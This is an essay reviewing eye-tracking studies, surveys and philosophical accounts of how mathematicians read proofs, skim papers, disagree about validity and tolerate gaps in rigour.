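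Even so, the recordings can't show whether a search succeeded, since the eyes make the same movement whether the reader finds the warrant, gives up or settles for a wrong one. In the 4k+1 argument, the false line about prime factors doesn't follow from anything else on the page. A reader could look back at the line above it a dozen times without seeing the error, because that requires thinking of a counterexample. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument and eight of the 18 students accepted it, so the mathematicians were clearly doing something that some of the students weren't, but much of it may have happened while their eyes were still.

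Inglis and Alcock also counted only searches that went back one line, but some steps depend on several earlier lines. For example, the contradiction at the end of the 4k+1 argument depends on both the false claim about prime factors and the fact that no prime on the list divides a.

The recordings also don't show why the students searched less. The students may not have noticed which lines needed a warrant, or they may have noticed but not tried as hard to find one. Inglis and Alcock leaned towards the second explanation because the students, too, looked back more at the steps that needed a warrant. But six steps needed a warrant and only two didn't, so the students would have looked back more at the first kind anyway.

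### The dispute over skimming

Inglis and Alcock also used the eye tracker to test the claim that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it carefully. A reader who skims should look at the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first reached it after half their reading time, and the undergraduates after two-thirds. A reader who goes through a proof once at a steady pace, then spends equally long rereading it, also reaches the last line at the halfway point. Inglis and Alcock concluded that neither group began by skimming. The result was the same for a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an overview ought to be most useful.

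In *On Mathematicians' Proof Skimming*, Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the data and concluded instead that mathematicians had frequently skimmed. One of their objections was that averaging over all six arguments could hide skimming if a mathematician skimmed some arguments and read others straight through. They therefore looked at each reading of each argument separately. For the argument about the integral of 1/x, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had completed a first read-through within 30 per cent of their reading time. They also thought that the arguments were too short to show much about how experts read.

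Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that an early look at the last line often isn't a sign of skimming. People blink, move their heads and glance away, so the eye tracker may briefly record them on a line they are not reading. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line of the integral argument after 0.6 per cent of the reading time and did not return there until the halfway point. In between, this person read steadily down the page, but Weber and Mejía-Ramos's measure counted this as a skim. Stray looks can only make the first visit to a line seem earlier, so any such errors would have worked against Inglis and Alcock's own conclusion. When they plotted the full eye movements of all 12 mathematicians reading this argument, the quickest first read-through took about 30 per cent of the reading time.

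Inglis and Alcock have the stronger case on this point, at least for the integral argument, because a full record of someone's reading is much better evidence than the timing of a single look. But they accepted that averages are a crude measure. They also agreed that it is surprising for so many mathematicians to report skimming if they don't do it, and considered that mathematicians may mean something else by the word or may skim only complicated proofs.

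In 2012 Inglis and Alcock also suggested that mathematicians who say they skim might be thinking of reading to understand, whereas the experiment had asked them to judge validity. A later eye-tracking experiment makes this less likely. Experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to judge its validity. The proofs were the argument about the integral of 1/x and a proof that the equation (n − 1)! = nᵏ − 1 has exactly three solutions in whole numbers, such as 4! = 5² − 1. Readers' eye movements were almost the same under both instructions, but they should have differed if people skimmed only when reading to understand. These proofs were also short, however, so longer texts had to be tested separately.

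### Reading whole research papers

For that test, Inglis and Alcock recruited ten permanent staff at a British university: five applied mathematicians, four pure mathematicians and one statistician. Each chose a paper they already planned to read but had not started. The papers were between four and 53 pages long and covered subjects from group theory to models of biological processes. Inglis and Alcock asked them to read as if preparing a short review for MathSciNet, a database of summaries of mathematical papers. Such a review states the main results and, where possible, sketches the main ideas of the proofs, so the participants were reading to understand. They took between 17 and 65 minutes.

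For each reader, Inglis and Alcock plotted position in the paper against time and fitted a smooth curve, so that a few stray looks would not count. They defined a skim as a curve that reaches the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten readers skimmed in this sense. Five read more or less straight through, and three more did the same and then reread certain sections. One got stuck in the introduction and never got much further, and one seems to have spent much of the second half writing notes, with his eyes off the screen. Inglis and Alcock also examined how each person read the first self-contained argument in the paper, line by line, and again found no skimming.

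If 92 per cent of mathematicians skimmed every paper before reading it closely, the chance of finding no skims among ten readers would be about one in a hundred billion. Inglis and Alcock emphasise this figure, but the survey asked only whether skimming is "not uncommon", and a person who skims one paper in five could reasonably agree. If all ten readers were like that, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of them skimmed. If they skimmed half the papers they read, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand. The study is therefore good evidence that mathematicians don't normally skim first, at least under these conditions, but it is poor evidence about whether they sometimes do.

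The conditions may also have discouraged skimming. Readers moved through the paper one page at a time with the cursor keys, so reaching the end of a 53-page text took longer than leafing through a printout. They also knew they were supposed to be able to write a review, which gave them a reason to read everything. The survey item was about proofs in respected journals, while the papers in the study included preprints that no journal had yet accepted.

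Some sociologists would say that reading a paper from start to finish is unusual. Greiffenhagen, writing about mathematical peer review in *Social Studies of Science*, distinguishes reading to appraise a paper from reading to use it. He cites Barany and MacKenzie, who describe mathematicians who want to use a paper as searching for key passages that might help with their own problems. Mathematicians might well call this skimming, but an eye tracker would not record the kind of skim Inglis and Alcock were looking for unless the useful passages happened to be near the end.

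Inglis and Alcock also consider the possibility that each entire reading they recorded, up to an hour long, was what mathematicians mean by a skim, and that the close line-by-line reading comes later or rarely happens. They suggest observing mathematicians at their ordinary work over a long period to find out. If the recorded readings were skims, the mathematicians in the survey may be describing their first reading fairly accurately but overestimating how often they follow it with a close one.

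## Whether mathematicians agree that a proof is valid

Selden and Selden expected mathematicians to agree almost uniformly about which short arguments are proofs. Inglis and Alcock found the same expectation among philosophers of mathematics, including Azzouni and Rav, and in popular books about mathematics. Inglis and Alcock's study and Weber's can be used to check this expectation. In the two studies together, 20 mathematicians judged the four student arguments about multiples of 3 and the flawed argument about primes of the form 4k+1.

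In the table, "7–5" means that seven readers called the argument valid and five called it invalid.

| Argument | Weber's 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's 18 undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3, odd and even cases | 0–8 | 0–12 | 9–9 |
| Multiples of 3, by contradiction | 7–1 | 7–5 | 11–7 |
| Multiples of 3, the five-line argument | 2–5, 1 undecided | 5–7 | 4–14 |
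| Multiples of 3, proof of the converse | 0–8 | 0–12 | 11–7 |
| 4k+1 primes | 0–8 | 0–12 | 8–10 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6–6 | 11–7 |
| Odd perfect numbers | 4–0, 4 undecided | not used | not used |
| When 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 | 2–0, 1 undecided | not used | not used |
| −3 as a square modulo a prime | 2–0 | not used | not used |

The mathematicians agreed completely on three of the five arguments that both groups read. They split on the other two, and on the integral.

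### Errors that nobody missed

All 20 mathematicians rejected all three clearly faulty arguments. Two of the three contain errors that a practised reader sees quickly. In the argument with odd and even cases, the student writes n² as (3n + 1)², turns this into 3 times a whole number plus 1, which is never a multiple of 3, and concludes in the next line that n² is a multiple of 3. The other, a proof of the converse, assumes its conclusion.

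The 4k+1 argument is harder to reject because its false line closely resembles a true one. The false line is that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The same statement is true for remainder 3. A product of primes that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so a number that leaves remainder 3 can't be a product of only those primes. The true statement is the main step in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+3.

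The claim about remainder 1 fails because two factors that leave remainder 3 also multiply to give remainder 1:

(4i + 3)(4j + 3) = 4(4ij + 3i + 3j + 2) + 1

With i = j = 0 this is 9, the number that the argument produces when 5 is the only prime on its list. Longer lists don't always expose the error. If the list is 5 and 13, the argument produces 65 + 4 = 69, which is 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3. But if the list is 5, 13 and 17, it produces 1,109, a prime that leaves remainder 1, so someone who tried only that list would not notice the error.

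All 20 mathematicians rejected the argument anyway. So a misstated step in a short argument seems fairly easy for them to catch, even when the theorem is true and the false line sounds plausible. But the conditions were favourable, because everyone knew they were judging validity and the argument is only nine lines of basic number theory. Inglis and Alcock's readers also gave only a verdict, most of them in silence, so a few may have rejected an argument for a poor reason.

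### Omissions that split the readers

All eight mathematicians in Weber's study saw that the fact about primes would fill the gap in the five-line argument. They still struggled to decide whether the argument was valid, because they didn't know which theorems the student was allowed to use.

Mathematician A tried to infer from the question what the students already knew. He thought it would be silly to set the problem to students who had seen the fact about primes, so he assumed that they hadn't. He called the argument invalid because of "an unjustified leap of logic" and said it would not get full credit. Mathematician D said the argument was correct and valid because the fact about primes is true, though students who had not yet proved that fact could not use it. Mathematician F withheld judgment. He said he would have accepted the argument from Weber, but with a student it would depend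 on what the student knew at that point.

Weber describes this as a distinction between a theorem's content and its status. The fact about primes was never in doubt, but its status depends on whether the community, here a class of beginners, has a legitimate reason to treat it as established. Five of the eight called the argument invalid, each with some reservation.

The undergraduates rejected the five-line argument more often than the mathematicians did, by 14 to 4, although the difference was not statistically significant. A student might reject the argument because they can't see why line 4 follows, while a mathematician might see why but want the reason on the page. The higher number of rejections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students have stricter standards.

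The proof by contradiction drew objections too, even though it was the only one of the four student arguments that Selden and Selden considered a proof. The student supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and shows by squaring that n² is not a multiple of 3 either. Fourteen of the 20 mathematicians accepted this. Weber's one dissenter objected to the awkward presentation of the first three lines. One of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians said that the student had most of the ingredients but just had not put them "all in the right order".

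Read literally, the proof also misses n = 1 and n = 2, because the student says that 3k is a positive integer, which makes 3k + 1 at least 4 and 3k + 2 at least 5. Allowing k to be zero fixes this small gap, and most readers would probably do so without noticing.

### The integral of 1/x

Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split six to six on a more advanced argument, which better shows what readers can reasonably disagree about. It is meant to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln x (the natural logarithm) plus a constant.

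1. For every power k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant.
2. Changing the constant turns this into (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus another constant. Call the fraction y.
3. Write m for k + 1. Rearranging gives x = (1 + ym)^(1/m).
4. Write n for 1/m. Then x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ, which tends to eʸ as n grows, "by properties of e".
5. So as k approaches −1, y approaches ln x.
6. Therefore the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

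The method gives the right numbers. With x = 2 and k = −0.99, the fraction y is about 0.6956, and ln 2 is about 0.6931.

Steps 4 and 6 are missing warrants, however. Step 4 would usually be justified by the fact that (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ when y is fixed, but here y changes as n grows. Step 6 assumes that if xᵏ tends to 1/x, the integral of xᵏ tends to the integral of 1/x. That is true here for positive x, but it fails for some sequences of functions, so a careful reader might want a reason. Anyone who knows enough analysis can supply both warrants.

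The mathematicians whom Inglis and Alcock quote had other worries. One pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm as the integral of 1/x and then define the exponential function from it, in which case the theorem is true by definition. This argument seemed to her to go in the opposite direction, and she could not tell which definitions it started from. Another was bothered by the phrase about properties of e, which he thought took a lot of calculus for granted. Still, the first said "I bet it works", and the second said it was "probably valid", with many assumptions "hidden under the hood".

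These objectors were therefore complaining about omissions that they expected someone could fill, whereas extra detail could not correct the false line in the 4k+1 argument. For these short arguments, the mathematicians all agreed about steps that were wrong but disagreed about steps that were missing or badly explained.

### Missed errors or different standards

Apart from objections to style, Inglis and Alcock suggested two explanations for the splits. Some mathematicians may have overlooked problems that others noticed, or mathematicians may have different standards of validity, which depend on the reader and the setting and affect how much detail a proof has to include. They suggested that conversations between mathematicians might help tell these explanations apart. If someone who accepted the integral argument had merely overlooked a problem, talking with someone who rejected it should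 quickly bring the two into agreement.

A larger study came close to this test. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research-active mathematicians judged a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, so the earlier splits were not just an accident of small samples. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident in their verdicts than those who accepted it.

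The mathematicians who had accepted the argument usually kept their verdict even after the researchers showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

This is good evidence that the accepting group had not simply overlooked the problem, since somebody had now pointed it out to them. It is less decisive than a conversation would be, because people often stand by a judgment they have just made, and nobody can reply when a reader dismisses a written objection. The word "usually" suggests that some mathematicians did change their minds, and they may well have overlooked the problem at first. A matching test would be to show those who rejected the argument a way to fill the gap and see whether they then accepted it.

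The difference in confidence can support either explanation. Readers can be more certain of a flaw they have found than of the absence of flaws, so rejections would be more confident than acceptances even if everyone had the same standard. But readers who accept an argument despite its hidden assumptions might also doubt whether they were too lenient. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians is also ambiguous. Pure mathematicians may demand more detail in a calculus proof, or they may be better at spotting what a limit argument assumes.

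Simple carelessness is unlikely to explain these disagreements. If all mathematicians had one standard and each misjudged an argument one time in ten, independently of the others, five or more of 12 would get the answer wrong only about four times in a thousand. Yet Inglis and Alcock found at least five dissenters on each of three arguments. Oversights would have to be much more common to produce these splits, but the same readers made none on the three faulty arguments. The calculation isn't conclusive, because a missing reason may be harder to notice than a false line.

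Weber's transcripts are the clearest evidence that mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid. All eight readers of the five-line argument had identified the missing fact but still reached different verdicts, so oversight doesn't explain their disagreement.

These eight may still have held the same standards. Mathematicians A, D and F all thought that a student may use only what the class has already proved. They disagreed because they had to guess what that was, or declined to guess. If Weber had told them which theorems the course had covered, they might have agreed.

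This adds a third possibility, that readers share a standard but imagine different circumstances. It may also explain part of the disagreement about the integral, since one objector complained that she couldn't tell what the author was taking as definitions. It is harder to apply to the 2013 study, where mathematicians who had seen the objection mostly kept their first verdict.

Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues for "rigour pluralism", the view that several models of informal proof are each good at explaining different features of rigour. This is a claim about theories of proof, and it could be true even if all mathematicians agreed on which proofs are valid. But if rigour has several functions, two competent readers could weigh them differently, and so apply different standards, without either making a mistake.

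### Proofs that nearly everyone accepts

These splits may exaggerate how much mathematicians disagree, because the researchers chose arguments that were open to dispute. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. Two were ordinary textbook proofs, one was purely visual, one relied on a computer, and one offered only empirical evidence, such as checked cases, for a general claim.

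In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019), more than 98 per cent of the 94 mathematicians accepted each of the two textbook proofs, and more than 98 per cent rejected the empirical argument. The rejection supports Weber's view that readers who accept a single line of a proof because of examples would not accept a theorem that way. The mathematicians disagreed about the other two arguments, with 62 per cent accepting the computer-assisted proof and 39 per cent the visual one.

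Weber and Czocher also found that the mathematicians considered the visual and computer-assisted proofs atypical. The mathematicians knew that many colleagues might not share their verdicts, and thought their own judgments depended on context. Different standards explain this more easily than missed errors do. Someone who rejects the 4k+1 argument would expect any colleague to agree after hearing about the number 9, and would not say that the verdict depends on context.

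Mathematicians thus seem to agree about the proofs they usually meet and to disagree about unusual ones. But the mathematicians who judged the integral argument divided equally, although it uses only algebra and limits, with no picture or computer. Weber and Czocher's study mainly varied the method of inference, while the disputes over the integral and the five-line argument were about how much the author had left out. Mathematicians can agree strongly about methods and still disagree about how much detail a proof needs. None of these studies used a representative sample of the proofs that mathematicians read, so they can't show how often two mathematicians would disagree about an ordinary one.

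### Agreement about other qualities of proofs

Mathematicians might agree on what a proof is, even if they apply the idea differently. Davies and colleagues asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain, in 40 words or fewer, what mathematicians mean by proof. They scored the responses by comparative judgement, in which judges see two responses at a time and choose the better one, so no one has to write a marking scheme. A statistical model turns the choices into scores. If two responses have scores a and b, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

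Twenty-nine mathematicians made 1,941 such choices. To see whether they agreed, Davies and colleagues repeatedly split them into two random halves, built a ranking from each half, and compared the rankings. The typical correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When ten judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16 did the same task, their correlation was 0.39. So the mathematicians were responding to more than good prose, and the researchers concluded that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say about proof.

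This agreement is about short descriptions, and the judges typically spent about ten seconds on each pair. Two mathematicians could prefer the same description of a proof and still disagree about the five-line argument, because one might take a phrase such as "each step follows logically from the last" to mean that the writer has to supply the logic, and the other that the reader does.

When mathematicians describe actual proofs, they often talk about qualities other than validity. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) searched posts from 2009 to 2013 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. People wrote "elementary proof" 269 times and "simple proof" 223 times, but "valid proof" only 20 times. Inglis and Aberdein had earlier found that mathematicians' ratings of proofs vary along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision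 and utility.

They then asked 112 mathematicians, nearly half of them doctoral students, to rate one proof on these dimensions. *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of admired proofs, calls it "simply the best" for its theorem, which says that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof pairs every line through two or more of the points with each point not on it, and picks the pair that is closest together. If that line contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point. A second line would then pass even closer to one of the points, which contradicts the choice of pair. The text relies on a diagram to show that the second line is closer and leaves the reader to work out the geometry.

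The ratings varied widely on all four dimensions, and the mathematicians fell into three groups. A group of 51 rated the proof high on aesthetics, precision and utility, and low on intricacy. Another 25 found it useful but rated it low on everything else, and the remaining 36 rated it low on all four. So 61 of the 112 were in groups that, on average, gave a celebrated proof low ratings for precision, which the researchers measured with the words careful, meticulous, precise and rigorous. The researchers did not ask whether the proof was valid, and many of these 61 may have thought it was. But precision is the dimension most closely related to missing detail, and the mathematicians disagreed about it after reading the same half-page of text.

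*As Thurston Says* found no significant link between these differences and a mathematician's research area or career stage. Only about 17 of the 112 mathematicians worked in applied mathematics, too few to reveal anything but a large difference, so this result need not conflict with the finding that applied mathematicians are more lenient about validity.

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, found much more agreement. They used comparative judgement to have 38 mathematicians assess how well several proofs of the same proposition explain it, and agreement was extremely high. The difference may partly come from the task. Inglis and Aberdein's participants rated a single proof on a scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", so each person had to decide how rigorous a proof must be to count as accurate. People who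 compare proofs don't need to make that decision.

Judging whether a proof is valid is more like rating it than comparing it with another proof, because the reader has to set a threshold. Mathematicians might therefore agree that the five-line argument leaves out more than a textbook proof does, and disagree only about how much a proof may leave out. Researchers could test this by writing several versions of one proof, each missing more steps than the last, and asking mathematicians first to rank them by completeness and then to say which are valid.

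## Which gaps mathematicians accept

In *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis sorted gaps by how far the author had worked out the missing reasoning. He measured this against what he called basic mathematical inferences, steps that the mathematical community lets people use in proofs "without any further need of argument".

### Three kinds of gap

Suppose somebody gives this proof that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6.

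1. One of the three numbers is even, so 2 divides the product.
2. One of them is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides the product.
3. Therefore 6 divides the product.

The proof gives no warrant for line 3. The correct warrant is that if two numbers have no common factor and both divide c, then their product divides c. An author who knows this but leaves it out creates what Fallis calls an "enthymematic gap", where the author has a complete proof in mind but writes down only part of it.

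Another author might write the same three lines in the belief that whenever two numbers divide c, so does their product. That is false, since 4 and 6 both divide 12 but 24 does not. Fallis calls this an "inferential gap", because the argument the author has in mind is not a proof.

Now suppose the author adds that "in the same way" the product of any k consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 1 × 2 × … × k, but has only checked the case of three numbers. This is an "untraversed gap" because the author hasn't tried to verify that each step follows by basic inferences. The claim is true, but the argument for three numbers doesn't directly extend to four. The product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 2, 3 and 4, but this doesn't show that it is divisible by 24, since 12 is also divisible by all three. The author also needs the fact that four consecutive numbers include two even ones,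 one of which is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides the product. The general case requires counting, for each prime, how many of the k numbers are multiples of that prime, of its square, of its cube and so on.

Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* links each kind of gap to a different failure by the proof's author. In an inferential gap the author has misjudged a step, in an enthymematic gap the author has not communicated a step, and in an untraversed gap the author has not carried out a step. A reader usually can't tell from the text which of these happened.

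Mathematicians have to learn how much to leave out. In *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a PhD student and his supervisor about a paper the pair had written together. The student knew the subject well and could present it, but he had never written a research paper for mathematicians. He and his supervisor spent two years revising his very detailed first draft.

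### Steps that nobody has worked through

Fallis calls an untraversed gap "universally untraversed" if no reader has worked through it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, he claims that such gaps are not unusual and that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing them as establishing their theorems.

In a proof with 50 cases, some could easily go unchecked. The author writes out three and states that the others are similar. Each reader tries one or two more, finds that they work and moves on. If nobody ever checks case 37, mathematicians believe the theorem partly because cases like it have worked before. That may be an excellent reason, but it is a generalisation from experience, not a deduction.

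Fallis's claim therefore weakens the idea that certainty sets mathematical proof apart. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) examines the related question of why mathematicians use only deductive proofs to establish that a claim is true. One alternative is a probabilistic proof, which shows only that a claim is extremely likely. The Miller–Rabin test uses randomly chosen numbers to look for evidence that a large odd number is not prime. If the number is not prime, each run misses this with probability at most one in four, so 20 independent runs all miss it with probability below one in a trillion. Few people would claim so low a risk of error for a long published proof with unworked steps, yet mathematicians accept the published proof and don't count the 20 runs as a proof.

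Kenny Easwaran has proposed a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on certainty. As Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) report in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, he thinks that a proof must be "transferable", meaning that a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. An expert who reads "the other cases are similar" can work through those cases, but one who reads the results of 20 random tests has to trust that the tester chose the numbers at random. This explains why mathematicians prefer deductive proofs, but it doesn't make the unworked steps any more likely to be correct.

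Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, argues that mathematics is reliable because different experts can check a proof step by step, and the community accepts it only after several of them have checked it. This gives less protection if the experts skip the same steps. If three experts each skip a random half, they leave about one step in eight unchecked. If all three skip whatever looks routine, they could leave close to half the steps unchecked.

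Sometimes a missing part of a proof turns out to be enormous. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. A first proof, announced in 1983, ran to more than 10,000 pages across 500 journal articles by over 100 authors. According to the online magazine Plus, fixing a problem in it took nine years and a further paper of over 1,000 pages. Mathematicians now agree that the classification is complete, though probably very few people have ever understood all of it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use the classification in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* to study how a community can know a theorem collectively.

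Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan was robust, but also accepted proofs that were fundamentally wrong. A published proof with an unworked step is therefore strong evidence that a complete proof exists, but it doesn't rule out error as a complete proof would. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such steps fail, which Fallis's argument doesn't estimate.

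### What referees let pass

Line Edslev Andersen interviewed fewer than ten mathematicians, apparently all tenured and working in Denmark, about how they referee proofs for journals and which gaps they accept. According to her later summary in *Reading Mathematical Proofs as Narratives*, they rely on experience of which methods usually prove which kinds of result. They don't read a part of a proof thoroughly if it goes as they expect, but they stop and read closely if something surprises them.

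On this evidence, referees accept a gap because the claim looks right and the method normally proves claims of that type, not because they have filled the gap themselves. Andersen compares this to following a story about a birthday party, where readers don't need to be told that the guest brought a present because they know how birthday parties go.

Her example is a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The author checks n = 1, assumes the formula for some n, and adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to get n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who has seen proofs by induction recognises the method without being told its name, and doesn't need to be told why these steps cover every n. The same reader would slow down if the author used an unusual idea to get from n to n + 1.

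Expectations can also come from the paper itself. The supervisor whom Andersen and colleagues interviewed looks at the general pattern of a proof and pays special attention when something raises a "red flag". He said that a paper may first show how an object behaves in several examples, and that these examples affect how he expects the proofs to go.

This way of reading should prevent gaps at the steps most likely to fail. If an author skips a surprising step, the referee will probably try to fill it in and ask for more detail if they can't. A referee may also ask for less detail in a straightforward part. The remaining gaps will mostly be at steps that look ordinary to both author and referee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andersen's interviews as support for Fallis, and they do show how a step could be published without anybody having worked through it.

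The interviews record only what a few referees say they do, though, and mathematicians' reports of skimming did not match their eye movements. The interviews also can't show that expected steps are right more often than surprising ones. That seems likely, since the expectations come from proofs that worked, but nobody in these interviews checked.

### Proofs as sketches of formal derivations

Philosophers disagree about why a proof with gaps can be rigorous. Many follow what Hamami calls the standard view, that a proof is rigorous if somebody could routinely translate it into a formal derivation. On this view, a gap is harmless if filling it in formally requires no new ideas.

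Saunders Mac Lane, who described a proof as a sketch detailed enough for such a translation, had worked on the idea in his 1934 doctoral dissertation. He started from two elementary moves: concluding q from p and "p implies q", and replacing a variable in a known theorem with a particular value. He noticed that the steps in ordinary proofs are complicated combinations of these moves, but that the same combinations keep recurring. He described 20 to 25 of them, such as replacing a term by its definition, applying a standard identity of algebra, or using a cited theorem in the only way that fits. An author can then shorten a proof to a list of these combinations, and a reader who knows them can reconstruct the missing lines.

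Line 4 of the five-line argument would be easy to treat this way. The student only needs to cite the fact about primes, because there is only one way to apply it to n·n = 3x.

Hamami (2019) separates two claims within the standard view. One describes how mathematicians in fact judge that a proof is rigorous, and the other is that a rigorous proof must be routinely translatable. Anyone who holds the standard view must also hold that a proof passes mathematicians' ordinary checks only if it can be translated. Evidence about how readers check proofs can count against this. On the most natural version of the view, a reader breaks a step into moves they already know, each of which breaks down into elementary ones. The readers in Weber's study who accepted a line because a few examples worked did not do this, although the lines they accepted could be translated.

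The strongest evidence for the standard view is that people have repeatedly used proof assistants to translate proofs into formal derivations, including proofs of the prime number theorem, the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem in group theory and the Jordan curve theorem. Those working on the last three found a number of gaps and filled them. Jody Azzouni adds that formal derivations explain why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct. He thinks a proof convinces other mathematicians that a derivation exists, but isn't itself an abbreviated derivation. His account fits the 4k+1 argument well, since no derivation follows that argument's route and all 20 mathematicians in the two studies rejected the argument.

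It fits the five-line argument less well. Given the fact about primes, a derivation certainly exists, and its existence doesn't depend on who is reading. Yet 12 of the same 20 mathematicians called the argument invalid.

Hamami made a more general objection in 2014, that the standard view doesn't correctly identify gaps. If every step needs an actual derivation, almost every published proof is full of gaps. If a derivation merely has to exist, one could state the axioms, write "therefore the prime number theorem" and have a proof with no gaps. Requiring the derivation to be routine avoids both results, but people who formalise proofs almost never find the work routine. Fenner Tanswell objects that one ordinary proof may correspond to many derivations, sometimes in different formal systems, so it is unclear which one the proof is supposed to indicate.

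Weatherall and Wolfson accept that correct proofs can generally be formalised, but they think this is because logicians designed formal systems to capture the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. On their account, the success of formalisation shows that the logic was well designed, and isn't what makes the proofs good.

Defenders of the test can accept this history, since a test built to match good examples can still detect a bad one. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad argues that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a derivation exists, whether or not the reader thinks of it in those terms. He also has to explain how short texts could reliably stand in for extremely long derivations. According to *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, his answer is that mathematicians have various strategies for meeting this standard despite the derivations'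 length.

On the standard view, a reader who finds a gap should break the step into smaller ones until each is an instance of a rule they know. If they can't, the author should write increasingly detailed versions until nobody sees any point in adding more detail.

### Proofs as moves that a field allows

Critics of the standard view start from what mathematicians do with proofs. Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought it would end mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs, so proofs matter for more than establishing which theorems are true. He added that readers who fill a gap draw on the background theory and the meaning of the terms, both of which a formal derivation leaves out.

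Rav gives a good account of why proofs are valuable, but it doesn't settle whether a given gap is safe. A defender of the standard view can agree with everything Rav wrote about methods and still want a derivation to exist.

In *How to think about informal proofs*, Larvor (2011) distinguishes inferences that are valid in any subject, such as concluding q from p and "p implies q", from inferences whose validity depends on what the argument is about. For example, a slippery-slope argument works only if the slope is really slippery and something pushes things down it. Larvor thinks that many mathematical steps are of the second kind. They are actions on diagrams, notation or mental models, and training in a field teaches people which actions are allowed.

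Knot theorists, for example, draw a knot as a flat diagram and change the drawing by three simple deformations called Reidemeister moves. Zoe Ashton points out in CSHPM Notes' *Rigor in Context* (2024) that nobody has to translate such a move into another language to see whether the author has made it correctly. A defender of the standard view would answer that the moves are safe because mathematicians have proved a theorem that they never change the knot, so each move is a citation of that theorem. Larvor's account better describes what the reader does, but the theorem justifies it.

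Older mathematics is harder for the standard view to explain. Euclid's first proposition builds an equilateral triangle from two circles and relies on the figure to show that the circles cross. For over two thousand years careful readers considered this kind of reasoning a model of rigour, but mathematicians now consider it a gap, because they have changed what they count as a sufficient reason. Hamami calls such cases "rigorization gaps". The standard view, that rigour means translatability into a formal proof, implies that the earlier readers were wrong to consider the reasoning rigorous. If rigour instead depends on what a community accepts, they were right by their own standards.

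On a community-based account, the reason for a step may not be written down anywhere, as Thurston found at Berkeley. Ashton thinks mathematicians judge a step by asking whether it would convince everyone in an imagined audience of all reasonable people. Silvia De Toffoli holds that an argument without obvious errors, which she calls a "simil-proof", can justify belief in a theorem even if somebody later finds a fallacy in it.

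All these accounts have to deal with the fact that communities make mistakes. Ashton's example is a proof that John von Neumann published in 1932, which was meant to rule out hidden-variable theories, those that add unobserved quantities to quantum mechanics. Physicists and mathematicians accepted it until John Bell published an objection in 1966. Grete Hermann had argued in 1935 that the proof was circular, but they largely ignored her. If rigour were whatever convinces the field, the proof would have been rigorous for more than 30 years. Ashton avoids this by appealing to an imagined audience rather than the actual one, and De Toffoli can say that people were justified in believing the result although they had no proof of it. On both accounts, a field's acceptance of a step is evidence that the step is sound but doesn't make it sound.

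According to these accounts, a reader who meets a gap in a proof should find out whether the field allows the kind of step it skips and whether the objects in this proof have the features that step needs. A reader from outside the field may have to ask someone or find a text that works through the step in full.

### "By a standard argument"

Authors often skip a step by writing that it follows "by a standard argument". Both accounts of rigour can be tested on the claims that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+3, of the form 4k+1 and of the form 5k+2. All three claims are true, and an author might say that each follows by Euclid's standard argument that there are infinitely many primes.

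For primes of the form 4k+3, the phrase is harmless. If the list of such primes were finite, the number one less than 4 times their product would leave remainder 3 on division by 4, so it would have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. That factor can't be on the list, because it would then divide 1. With 3 and 7 as the list, the number is 83, a new prime of the same form. Anyone who knows Euclid's argument can reconstruct this in a few minutes.

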